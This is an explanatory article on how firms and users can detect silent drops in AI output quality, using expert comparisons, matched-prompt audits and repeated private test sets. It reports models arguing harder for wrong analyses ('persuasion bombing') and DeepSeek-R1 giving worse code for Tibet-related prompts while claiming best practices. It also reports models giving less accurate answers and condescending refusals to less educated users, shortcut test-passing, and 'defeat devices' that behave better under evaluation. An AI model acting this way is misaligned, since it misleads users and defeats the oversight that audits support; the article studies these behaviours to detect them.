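Reviewers can check for a false citation or a wrong total because the citation and the figures are on the page. Anyone can search for the cited article, add up the column again, or compare a quoted clause with the contract. This is tedious but takes little expertise.

A stale assumption is harder to find because it can pass the same checks. The figure of 40,000 clinics may come from a real survey that is seven years old. A reader who follows the citation will find the number in the survey but won't learn that clinics have merged since. Likewise, a legal draft can rely on a real case that a higher court later overruled.

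An omission gives the reviewer nothing to look up. A supply contract without a cap on the supplier's liability reads as smoothly as one with it. Similarly, a memo with shallow analysis may compare three competitors on price without considering how quickly they could copy the product.

In a realistic case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a vendor's own test of AI on tax work, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. The seller must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale, so Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, but the agent didn't mention that deadline. If her sale fell through and took another year, she could lose the tax break even though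 everything the agent told her was true.

Omissions are also harder to spot when the model has to find its own material. The best model scored 12% on *GDPx*, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes the test's finance task as a mock company purchase with about 2,000 files to search. If a model overlooks a debt in one of those files, its report won't mention the debt, and a manager who hasn't read the files has no way to notice.

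Low scores like these make a bad document weak evidence of a silent quality drop, because a model often fails at work this hard even when its quality hasn't dropped. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model also scored low, with 43.2% on the company's own management-consulting tasks and 53% on a finance benchmark.

### How experts compared documents in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how professionals judge such documents. It was designed to measure AI models, but it also shows how hard the judging is. The study collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and financial analysts, and tested models on 220 of them. For each task, experts from the same occupation saw the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled documents, one of which was produced by a human professional.

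The blinding was imperfect because the researchers, who worked at OpenAI, removed model names from file names but left style and content unchanged. Output from OpenAI's models contained many em dashes, Claude's was often in the first person, and Grok's sometimes included the name Grok.

Graders took over an hour on average to make a comparison, and 109 minutes when they were seeing the task for the first time. A professional needed about 404 minutes to do the task from scratch, so judging the work properly took more than a quarter as long as producing it. Few clients spend that much time reading a memo.

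Even so, the graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. To see what this implies, assume that one document is always better, that every grader has the same chance *a* of picking it, and that graders make their mistakes independently. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.71

This gives *a* ≈ 0.82, so a single expert comparing both documents would pick the worse one almost one time in five. The calculation assumes that one document is better, but two professionals may want different things from a report.

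The new graders also rated how serious the failures were in comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to the human. They rated the model's document unfit for use or worse in about 29% of cases, including roughly 3% rated "catastrophic", a category for dangerous errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, they thought the model's document was better than the human's. The most common rating, at about 48%, was "acceptable but subpar", for documents that a client could have used but that were weaker than the human's. The degraded market-size memo fits this last category.

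Appearance can also influence reviewers' comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude scored higher overall, but The Decoder (2025) noted that its advantage disappeared on plain text, while PDFs, spreadsheets and other formatted files made up over 80% of the documents. A model whose reasoning got worse but whose formatting stayed good could therefore lose fewer comparisons than it should.

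In the study, researchers ran GPT-5 and an older model, o3, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and both did better at higher effort. Lowering the default effort caused a silent drop in Claude Code's quality in March 2026, so a provider that made the same change in a general chat product could weaken client documents as well as code.

### Later results

In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, matching or beating the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. A later conference poster on *GDPval* reported roughly 74% for the best model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT‑5.5.

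As models' scores rise, human work becomes less useful as a reference answer. A model that matches or beats the professional 85% of the time could get noticeably worse and still match or beat her in most comparisons. Comparing one model with another avoids this problem. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported results on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that rates models in Elo points, as in chess. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its next flagship model, has no GDPval score in its table of professional tasks.

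Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GDPval-AA v2 on Astra itself and found a drop of about 45 points from GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took fewer steps, 24 per task compared with Sol's 45. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 45 points means that the stronger model should win this share of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−45/400)) ≈ 0.56

On this kind of work, Sol would have won about 56 of every 100 comparisons with Astra, although a firm that moved from Sol to Astra would have had good reason to expect better documents, since Astra scored higher on many other tests. This difference was public, but if a provider secretly made a change of the same size, a client who read one document at a time would be very unlikely to notice.

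### Why one document is harder to judge than two

GDPval's graders could compare two documents, which clients can almost never do. If only one document had a sensitivity table, a grader could notice the difference and would need only enough knowledge to work out why the other lacked it. A client with a single document has to think of asking about sensitivity analysis herself.

She also needs a standard for what counts as good enough, and that standard can rise over time, as it did among Chatbot Arena's voters. If she compares two reports on the same question from the same week, she judges both by the same standard.

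Clients usually commission a report because they don't know the answer, so those who most need it are often the least able to see what is missing from it. For example, a dentist could tell a software company that few clinics would change their scheduling system, but the company asked a consultant because it had no dentist.

### What happens to the reader's attention

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on business tasks with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Many of these trained professionals ended up with the model's mistake even though they were solving the problem themselves.

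Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so the size of the effect is out of date. The task was also too hard for the model, whereas in a silent quality drop the model could normally have done it. In both situations, though, the consultant receives a confident analysis and has to notice that she should not use this one.

A stronger model may make quality drops harder to detect. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm. They had to judge the applicants' math ability, and the data came from an international test of adult skills, according to a description quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*. Big Think reported that recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with the weaker AI. They spent less time on each résumé,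 followed the recommendations blindly, and did not improve with practice. Recruiters with the weaker AI stayed more alert and critical.

Dell’Acqua explains this with a model of incentives, and a simplified version shows how it could affect someone reading AI-written memos. Suppose an hour of careful checking costs $150 and finds half of all serious faults, and a fault that gets through costs $2,000. If a share *p* of memos contain such a fault, checking one memo saves on average:

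*p* × 0.5 × $2,000 = *p* × $1,000

Checking is therefore worthwhile only if more than 15% of memos are faulty. A manager whose model gets 20% wrong should check every memo. If a new model gets only 5% wrong, she can reasonably stop. If a serving fault then silently raises the error rate back to 20%, she should start checking again, but she won't know to because she no longer reads closely enough to notice the errors.

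The recruiter study only partly supports this explanation. It compared people who had better AI with people who had worse AI, rather than following one group through a drop in quality. Its algorithm also scored applicants rather than writing memos.

A suspicious reader may ask the model whether its analysis is right. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes a later study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who did this. When they challenged the analysis, the models argued harder for it instead of reconsidering, with appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, even when the analysis was wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the models also gave users large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. The researchers called this behavior "persuasion bombing".

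In the market-size example, the consultant might ask whether 25% is a safe assumption. The model could respond with four more pages about dental software, and she might feel more confident without having seen the range. She can learn little from a firm defense about whether the analysis is right, since a model should also defend a correct one.

MIT Sloan quoted study co-author Hila Lifshitz as saying, "The entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." That worry is fair when reviewers question the same model that wrote the document. It applies much less when they recalculate the figures themselves or give the same assignment to someone else.

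### The Deloitte refund

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. According to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*, the report came out on July 4, 2025, and its errors came to light in August.

Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed them afterward. Accounting Times reported that he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. According to Fortune (2025), he then alerted the media, and Deloitte investigated. Anyone could have searched for the missing articles, but Rudge had a reason to look because he worked in the field and knew the people named as their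 authors.

In early October, the department quietly posted a corrected version. The original had included three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. According to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a reprinted press story, the corrections removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, rewrote the reference list and fixed typing errors. Deloitte admitted using AI and, according to CFO Dive, refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the roughly A$440,000 contract.

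Nothing in the public accounts of the Deloitte case suggests a silent quality drop. Inventing references is an ordinary mistake for language models, and nobody has shown that Deloitte's model was working below its real ability. The case is useful because it shows which faults come to light after delivery, and all the reported errors were ones a reader could look up.

Rudge went further and argued that nobody could trust the report's recommendations either. PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report* quotes him as blaming a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology". False references do make careless analysis more likely, though they don't prove that any particular recommendation was wrong. The absence of false references is even weaker evidence that the analysis is sound. If Deloitte had removed every invented source before delivery, the analysis would have been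 no better or worse, but Rudge would have lost the clue that made him suspicious.

### Redoing a tenth of the work

A firm can create the missing comparison by having a random tenth of its assignments done twice, the second time by a person or an independent AI system with the same instructions and files. Whoever prepares the original should not know which assignments were chosen, so that nobody takes extra care over them. If an AI system does the second version, it should come from another provider, because two products from the same company could share a fault.

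Someone else removes names, puts both documents in the same template and shuffles their order. A reviewer who has seen neither then chooses the one she would rather send to the client and writes down why before she learns which is which. GDPval suggests that the shared template matters because it hides some of the style that can identify a model and reduces the advantage of attractive slides.

Suppose the firm does this for 20 assignments, not counting ties, and reviewers prefer the reference answer in 15 of them. If neither source were better, each choice would be like a coin toss, and the probability of 15 or more choices for the reference would be about 0.021 (21,700 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences). A two-sided sign test doubles this to include equally lopsided results against the reference, giving p ≈ 0.04. A result this lopsided would therefore happen by chance in about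 one of every 24 such reviews.

With 20 pairs, the test reliably detects only large differences:

| How often reviewers prefer the reference in the long run | Chance of 15 or more out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (no difference) | 2% |
| 56% (like Sol against Astra) | 7% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 75% | 62% |
| 90% | 99% |

With 30 pairs, the firm would need 21 choices for the reference, and its chance of detecting the 75% preference would rise to about 80%. It would need nearly 500 pairs to detect the 56% preference equally often.

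Collecting enough pairs is also slow. Claude Code's decline in 2026 lasted almost seven weeks. To collect 20 pairs in that time by duplicating a tenth of its work, a firm would have to complete about 200 assignments, or nearly 30 a week. A small consultancy that completes 200 a year would get its answer long after the provider had fixed the fault. It could duplicate a larger share, but that would take more time. At GDPval's averages, a human reference takes 404 minutes to write and the comparison another 109, so duplicating one assignment in ten adds an average of about 51 minutes to every assignment. If another AI system writes the reference, the comparison alone adds about 11 minutes.

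A clear preference for the reference also doesn't prove that quality has fallen, because the reference may have been better all along. The firm needs an earlier round for comparison, but changes between rounds are also hard to detect with small samples. If reviewers preferred the reference in 10 of 20 pairs last quarter and 15 of 20 this quarter, Fisher's exact test, which compares the two shares, gives p ≈ 0.19, so chance could easily produce a change of that size.

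The reviewers' written reasons can help the firm identify something specific to look for. If eight of the 15 reasons this quarter mention a missing sensitivity analysis and none did last quarter, the firm can go back to the other nine-tenths of its memos and check which of them lack a range.

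## Comparing answers to matched prompts

Some quality drops may depend on what a user mentions or who she appears to be. A user who suspects this can create her own reference answers with matched prompts, which ask for the same work and differ only in whether they include the suspicious feature. Researchers often call that feature a trigger.

### Setting up the pairs

Suppose a firm builds leave calendars for hospitals around the world, and one of its developers suspects that a model writes worse code when she mentions Tibet. If she asks for the date-merging function once with the word and once without, the answers may differ by chance. A proper audit takes more work:

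1. She chooses one trigger and writes it down before she sees any answers. It could be a topic, a named organization, a description of the user or a stated purpose, such as preparing for an exam.
2. She writes two prompts for each of 200 coding tasks. One mentions "a hospital in Tibet" and the other "a hospital in Peru", and the rest of the text and all the settings are identical.
3. A script sends the 400 prompts in random order, so that a server fault halfway through affects both versions about equally.
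4. The script repeats each prompt several times in fresh sessions, with saved memory switched off, so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones.
5. A colleague deletes the place names from the answers. A test program, or a reviewer who doesn't know which prompt led to which answer, then grades each one as a pass or a fail.
6. The developer compares the two results for each task.

The neutral prompt names a country because a prompt without one would be shorter and would lack any location, not just Tibet. If the Tibet prompt then got worse answers, the cause could be the mention of Tibet or simply the extra detail.

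A user comparing answers to matched prompts should count refusals separately from poor answers, because she can see a refusal. The detail she suspects of triggering worse answers also has to be irrelevant to the task. If a hospital in Tibet needs a calendar with local festivals, the Tibetan version is harder, so a worse answer may only reflect that difficulty. This method can't test some suspicions. An engineer who thinks a model is weak at writing software to train language models cannot remove that topic and still ask for the same work.

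### Measuring ordinary inconsistency first

The developer should run the Peru prompts twice and compare the results before she tests the trigger. When *WatchPoint* made this kind of comparison by accident, 11.5% of tasks passed in one set-up and failed in the other. At that rate, about 23 of her 200 tasks would switch between pass and fail with no change to the prompt, roughly half in each direction. She should also compare Peru with a second neutral country, such as Chile, to see how a harmless change of wording affects the results.

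A harmless change to a prompt can change many individual results without changing the average. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four models the same 433 exam questions in Persian and in English. The advantage of English ranged from −0.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 2.5 points for Grok 4. The pooled difference was not statistically significant, though a moderate advantage for Grok 4 remained possible. Models answered many questions correctly in only one language, but these differences roughly canceled out. Someone who collected only the questions that models failed in Persian would have had a long list of misleading evidence that they did worse in Persian.

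A baseline from one model may not suit another. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026), changing the scientific framing of a problem had larger effects on three Claude models than on three GPT models. The paper reports this difference only for those six models, not for the Claude and GPT families in general.

Spreading a task over several messages can lower answer quality far more than rewording it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces. In one school math problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asked how long the boy would need, then gave one fact per message.

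The researchers ran 15 models on six kinds of task, ten times per instruction. Performance fell from about 90% with the full instruction to 65% in conversation. In their detailed results, the relative loss averaged 39% across all models and tasks. When the models received all the pieces in one message as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the new wording accounted for little of the loss.

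Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best runs (the 90th percentile for each instruction) were only 16% worse in conversation, but the gap between their best and worst runs (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to guess at missing details early and then build on their wrong guesses. Setting the temperature to zero helped little, leaving a gap of around 30 points in conversation.

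Newer models still have this problem. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated users who also changed their minds and switched tasks. GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on math but only from 86% to 80% on software repairs, where Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86% to 84%. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to 0% on software repairs in conversation, largely because it used up its allowance of tool calls, so its score reflects the limits of the test as much as the model's coding ability.

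Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models that looked up documents before answering and found an average loss of 11.7%. For some of their systems, much of the loss came from the rewording, because the reworded questions retrieved different documents. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) found that 40–73% of tasks, depending on the model, lost behavior that had worked earlier over eight turns of coding. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that recovered 75–100% of the loss on math problems.

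In an audit, both conversations in a pair need the same number of messages, preferably one. If a developer gets poor code at the end of a long chat about Tibet and good code at the start of a short one about Peru, conversation length probably explains the difference.

### Testing 200 pairs

Suppose the developer's audit gives these results:

| | Passes with Tibet | Fails with Tibet |
|---|---|---|
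| Passes with Peru | 140 | 24 |
| Fails with Peru | 8 | 28 |

The pass rate is 82% with Peru and 74% with Tibet, a gap of 8 points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, ignores the 168 tasks on which both versions passed or both failed. It uses only the 32 flips. Like the sign test on client documents, the exact version treats them as coin tosses and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8:

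*p* = 2 × [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + … + C(32,8)] / 2³² ≈ 0.007

Here C(32,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tosses out of 32, and the test is again two-sided. Chance alone would produce such a split in about one audit in 143. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 3 to 13 points, so the effect could be trivial or serious.

Pairing the answers removes the variation between easy and hard tasks, which has nothing to do with Tibet. If she had treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, the same pass rates would have given *p* ≈ 0.05.

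With five answers to each prompt, she can count a task as passed if at least three answers pass, which keeps the number of pairs at 200. If she treated all 1,000 pairs of answers as independent, *p* would usually be too small, because answers to the same task tend to pass or fail together.

A bigger problem arises if Tibet was one of 20 triggers she tried. With 20 independent tests of harmless words, the chance that at least one gives *p* below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance that at least one does as well as 0.007 is about 13%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the usual threshold by the number of tests:

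0.05 / 20 = 0.0025

Her result misses this threshold. The Holm correction, which the Iranian exam study used, has the same 0.0025 threshold for the smallest *p* and looser thresholds for the rest.

The developer should therefore repeat the audit on new tasks with Tibet as the only trigger, which lets her use the ordinary threshold of 0.05. If the true effect is as large as the one she saw, 200 new pairs would be enough to confirm it about 75% of the time, and 400 pairs more than 95% of the time. The larger number is safer because the biggest of 20 gaps is probably partly due to chance, so the real effect is likely to be smaller.

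### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike ran a large audit of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, each combined with 121 versions of a system prompt. The basic version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a setting, such as "for a financial institution", and a place or group, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

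Without these additions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about eight more flawed answers per hundred.

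A user would have had trouble noticing the change from the model's description of its work. In one example, CrowdStrike asked for code to process PayPal payments at a financial institution based in Tibet. The code contained hard-coded passwords or keys and wasn't valid PHP, the intended language, yet the model's answer included a claim to have followed "PayPal's best practices". The same request without the line about Tibet produced secure code.

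The Tibet figure doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning Tibet, because the prompt also added an industrial control system to the baseline. A prompt about an industrial control system based in the USA would have been a closer match. CrowdStrike lists both phrases among its additions, but its post gives no rate for the two combined.

Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If all the answers were independent and the baseline also came from 250, *p* would be about 0.03. With 120 versions compared against the baseline, the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.0004. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made code significantly less secure, but doesn't mention correcting for multiple tests.

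This rough calculation probably understates CrowdStrike's evidence. The number of versions fits a design that combined each place or group with 12 settings. If CrowdStrike used that design, it had 3,000 answers for Tibet alone, and an average gap of eight points across them would be far too large to be chance. Outsiders can't check this unless CrowdStrike publishes the pooled counts.

Another AI model graded the code. CrowdStrike compared its grades with a person's on 85 answers and found that it identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time. Random grading errors would tend to make a real gap between matched prompts look smaller. But the grader might have been harsher on code that contained the word "Tibet", and CrowdStrike does not say whether it hid such words from the grader.

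DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It sometimes planned the whole answer in its reasoning and then declined in a single sentence. These visible refusals complicate the comparison because if the model refuses mostly easy tasks, the code it writes will look worse on average even if its quality on each task hasn't changed.

CrowdStrike tested the published weights directly, which rules out a filter in DeepSeek's app or API as the cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply might have taught it to associate certain names with bad things. That association could then have affected its code. This would resemble emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behavior causes bad behavior in unrelated areas.

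CrowdStrike presents this only as a possibility. A simpler possibility is that unusual prompts lead to worse code regardless of their political content. Phrases about obscure but uncontroversial places would help to test that idea. So would the rates for "run by the Islamic State", a phrase CrowdStrike included but did not discuss.

### Users described as less educated or less fluent

A trigger can also be a description of the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small open model Llama 3 8B by putting short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 1,000 came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

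All three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native speaker of English. The study's most closely matched biographies were pairs that differed only in education, with the same hobbies and very similar language. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
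|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus scored 2.4 points lower for a less educated American user than for a more educated one, and the gap was 25.5 points for Iranian users. GPT-4's scores barely changed, although they fell two to three points on SciQ with another set of biographies of less educated users.

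Llama's results show why the neutral prompt needs a biography too. Compared with no biography, Llama scored lower for every user in the table, so it appears to discriminate against all of them. Its score fell by 21 points for the highly educated American, more than for the less educated one. But it scored 89–91% with six other biographies of highly educated people, so the drop for the educated users probably came from something in the wording of the biographies in the table.

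Users could see part of Claude's drop in accuracy, because it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. When asked which bombs release an unusually large share of their energy as heat, it correctly named nuclear bombs when there was no biography but told a less educated Russian user that it was not comfortable discussing explosives. The researchers also found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users. Refusals probably don't explain the whole 25-point gap, so some of these users were likely getting wrong answers with no warning.

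The researchers suggest that the models picked up human prejudice from their training data. They also suggest that people who rated responses during training may have preferred answers that confirmed their own mistaken beliefs, which could have taught the models to give less accurate answers to less educated users.

The biographies were crude. A language model wrote many of them, including one for a Russian villager named Alexei who says that book learning is "not my strong". The researchers acknowledge that these caricatures may exaggerate the effect. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question, though a chatbot that remembers personal details could have similar information about them.

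The three models are also old. All date from 2024 or earlier, though MIT News' *Study* described the findings in February 2026 as being about leading AI models. The nearest newer test is in *Lost in Translation* by Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026). They had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at four levels of skill, then gave 34 open models a sample of 5,000 translations, all requests for help with writing. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

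Improving a prompt by one level in a single aspect, such as spelling or the development of ideas, raised the answer's quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points. Going from the lowest level to the highest would therefore add about 0.1 to 0.4 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The pattern mostly held when the researchers compared prompts with similar meanings, except that prompts with better grammar then got slightly worse answers.

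A clumsy prompt may also leave out part of the request. Human reviewers gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so some had lost part of it. The grading model judged each answer against a good translation of the original request, so a model could lose points for not following an instruction that was missing from its prompt. The user gets a worse answer either way, but the drop would suggest that the model treats less fluent people differently only if the prompt had kept its meaning.

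Zhou and colleagues varied how a person writes but not what she reveals about her education. They also tested no closed models. It is not yet known whether today's leading commercial models still give worse answers to someone like Alexei.

### Ferrara's defeat-device test

In the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, software in diesel cars recognized an emissions test and adjusted the engine to pass it. Regulators call such a component a defeat device. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the idea to AI models that behave differently when someone is evaluating them. His definition has three conditions:

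- A discriminator is some feature of the input that is more common in tests than in ordinary use, or the reverse.
- A concealed switch means that the model's answers change systematically with this feature, and neither the model nor its operator has declared it.
- A performance gap means that the model scores better in tests than in use, by the standard the test claims to apply.

In symbols, the third condition requires the difference between the average scores to be at least some positive amount Δ:

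E_test[score] − E_use[score] ≥ Δ > 0

A visible refusal does not meet the second condition. Anthropic's original Fable 5 safeguard is a borderline case because users could not see it in the answers, but the company had described it in the system card.

DeepSeek-R1's reaction to mentions of Tibet could meet all three conditions even if the model never detects that it is being tested. Standard coding benchmarks seldom mention Tibet, so the model would score better on them than it performs for a developer in Lhasa. A company that chose the model for its benchmark scores would be misled, much as buyers of the diesel cars were.

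To find such devices, Ferrara proposes varying one type of trigger at a time while the task stays fixed. He names five types:

| Trigger type | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt pattern | A multiple-choice format typical of tests |
| Metadata | The endpoint or the system prompt |
| Actor identity | Signs that the user is a researcher |
| Distribution fingerprint | Resemblance to benchmark questions seen in training |
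| Oversight signature | Signs that someone is monitoring the model |

The result is five numbers, one for each type, that show how much the model's behavior changes. For a sound model, all five should be small. If one is much larger than the rest, it points to the feature that triggers the switch. The method needs only ordinary access to a model, so outsiders could use it on closed systems.

Ferrara presents the proposal as part of a research agenda and says it has no reported empirical validation. In the studies above, Llama's science score fell sharply with some biographies of highly educated people but not with others, so a large number for actor identity might reflect the wording of one description rather than who the user is. Each type needs several differently worded versions and its own neutral comparison.

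The trigger types also overlap. CrowdStrike put its phrases in the system prompt, which Ferrara classes as metadata, but they were also specific words and often described who was running the project. Five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), even if the auditor tries only one phrase of each type. Ferrara acknowledges that the method would miss a sixth kind of trigger and that a model could in principle learn to recognize the audit.

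### Why a gap does not identify its cause

If the developer repeats her audit on 400 new tasks and the gap remains, she has good evidence that mentioning Tibet makes the code fail more often. The model may have learned this in training. Or the provider may have added a filter that changes certain prompts before they reach the model, or a router that sends them to a cheaper model. Any of these could have produced her original 24 and 8.

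CrowdStrike could rule out filters and routing because anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and run it. With a closed model, the developer can check the model name in the response and test whether the same model is answering both kinds of prompt. Finding a different model would suggest routing. If the model is the same, the cause could still be training or a hidden filter.

Tracing the gap to the model's weights would not show that anyone intended it. Ferrara's definition of a defeat device does not require intent, because training can produce one without anyone planning it. In the Volkswagen case, university researchers measured the gap between laboratory and road emissions before the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company over a specific piece of software.

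## Repeating fixed tests over time and across providers

Matched prompts can't reveal a fault that makes every answer worse, because it affects both answers in each pair equally. To detect such a fault, the developer has to send the same requests again later or to another provider that claims to serve the same model.

### Building a private test set

She can start with work her firm has already finished. A closed bug report gives her a complaint, the code before the fix, and tests the fixed code must pass. *Benchmarking the agents that write our code*, a post by engineers at the health company Fullscript, gives two reasons for building a test set from past work. Public benchmarks don't cover a company's own code and conventions, and their published solutions leak into training data over time.

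The set of tasks should stay private. AI Stupid Level, a website that retests about 25 models on a schedule, stopped publishing its tasks because providers had optimized against them, according to its *How we test AI models and detect drift*. The grader also needs some tests that the model never sees. In one of the site's tasks, a model can pass every visible test by treating two payments of the same amount as duplicates, which would stop a customer from buying the same item twice. Models took that shortcut in 8 of 18 runs.

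The most useful tasks are ones the model usually passes but a slightly weaker model would often fail, because a task the model always fails can't reveal a drop in quality and a task it passes easily will reveal only a large one.

Next, the developer freezes everything she controls: the exact prompts, the dated model name, the reasoning effort, the temperature, the length limit and the tools the model may use. She also freezes the grading software. If another AI model grades the answers, she should run a fixed copy of it or regrade some old answers each time.

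Tests with fixed settings can miss changes to a product's defaults. If she had fixed Claude Code's reasoning effort at high in February 2026, her tests would have missed Anthropic's switch to medium in March. Tests sent straight to the API would have missed all three of the Claude Code changes that spring. She needs two versions of the test, one with every setting fixed and one run through the product with its default settings, as her colleagues use it. If only the second gets worse, the cause is probably in the product or its defaults.

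She has to record the baseline before she suspects anything, ideally over several days and at different hours. For each run she saves the full answer, the model name in the response, the token counts and any refusals. AI Stupid Level leaves refused tasks out of the score. Models tend to refuse the harder tasks, which can make the score look too good, so the site shows how many tasks remain. It also stores a fingerprint of every prompt and test with each result, so nobody mistakes a change in the test for a change in the model.

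### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose the model passes a share *p*₁ of tasks in the first period and *p*₂ in the second. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall (its power), the number of tasks in each period is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this gives:

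7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.10² ≈ 290

| Change in quality | Fall in the average | Tasks per period |
|---|---|---|
| All requests fall from 80% to 70% | 10 points | 290 |
| All requests fall from 80% to 77% | 3 points | 2,940 |
| 0.8% of requests fall from 80% to 40% | 0.32 points | 246,000 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the fall. A long baseline helps somewhat. If the developer already knows the old pass rate from thousands of runs, she needs only about 140 new runs to detect the 10-point fall.

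The last row uses the share of requests that Anthropic's 2025 routing fault affected at first. At 100 tasks a day, she would need almost seven years to collect enough tasks for one period. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests. The same loss of quality in each affected answer would then have lowered the average by 6.4 points, and about 680 tasks would have been enough if she had run them all within that hour. Sticky routing would have raised both task counts, because one account's requests were not independent.

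Detecting a drop is far easier for someone who knows which server answered each request. They can compare the two groups of servers directly, and by the formula they need only about 20 requests from each group to detect a fall from 80% to 40%. Anthropic could have made that comparison, but its customers could not tell which servers had answered them.

### When reusing the same tasks helps

The formula assumes that the two periods use unrelated tasks. If the developer runs the same tasks both times, the number depends on *d*, the share of tasks that flip in either direction:

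*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For the 10-point fall, if 15% of tasks go from pass to fail and 5% go the other way, *d* is 0.20 and she needs about 150 tasks instead of 290. For the 3-point fall, she needs about 1,000 tasks instead of 2,940 if 11.5% of tasks flip, the share that *WatchPoint* found between two identical set-ups.

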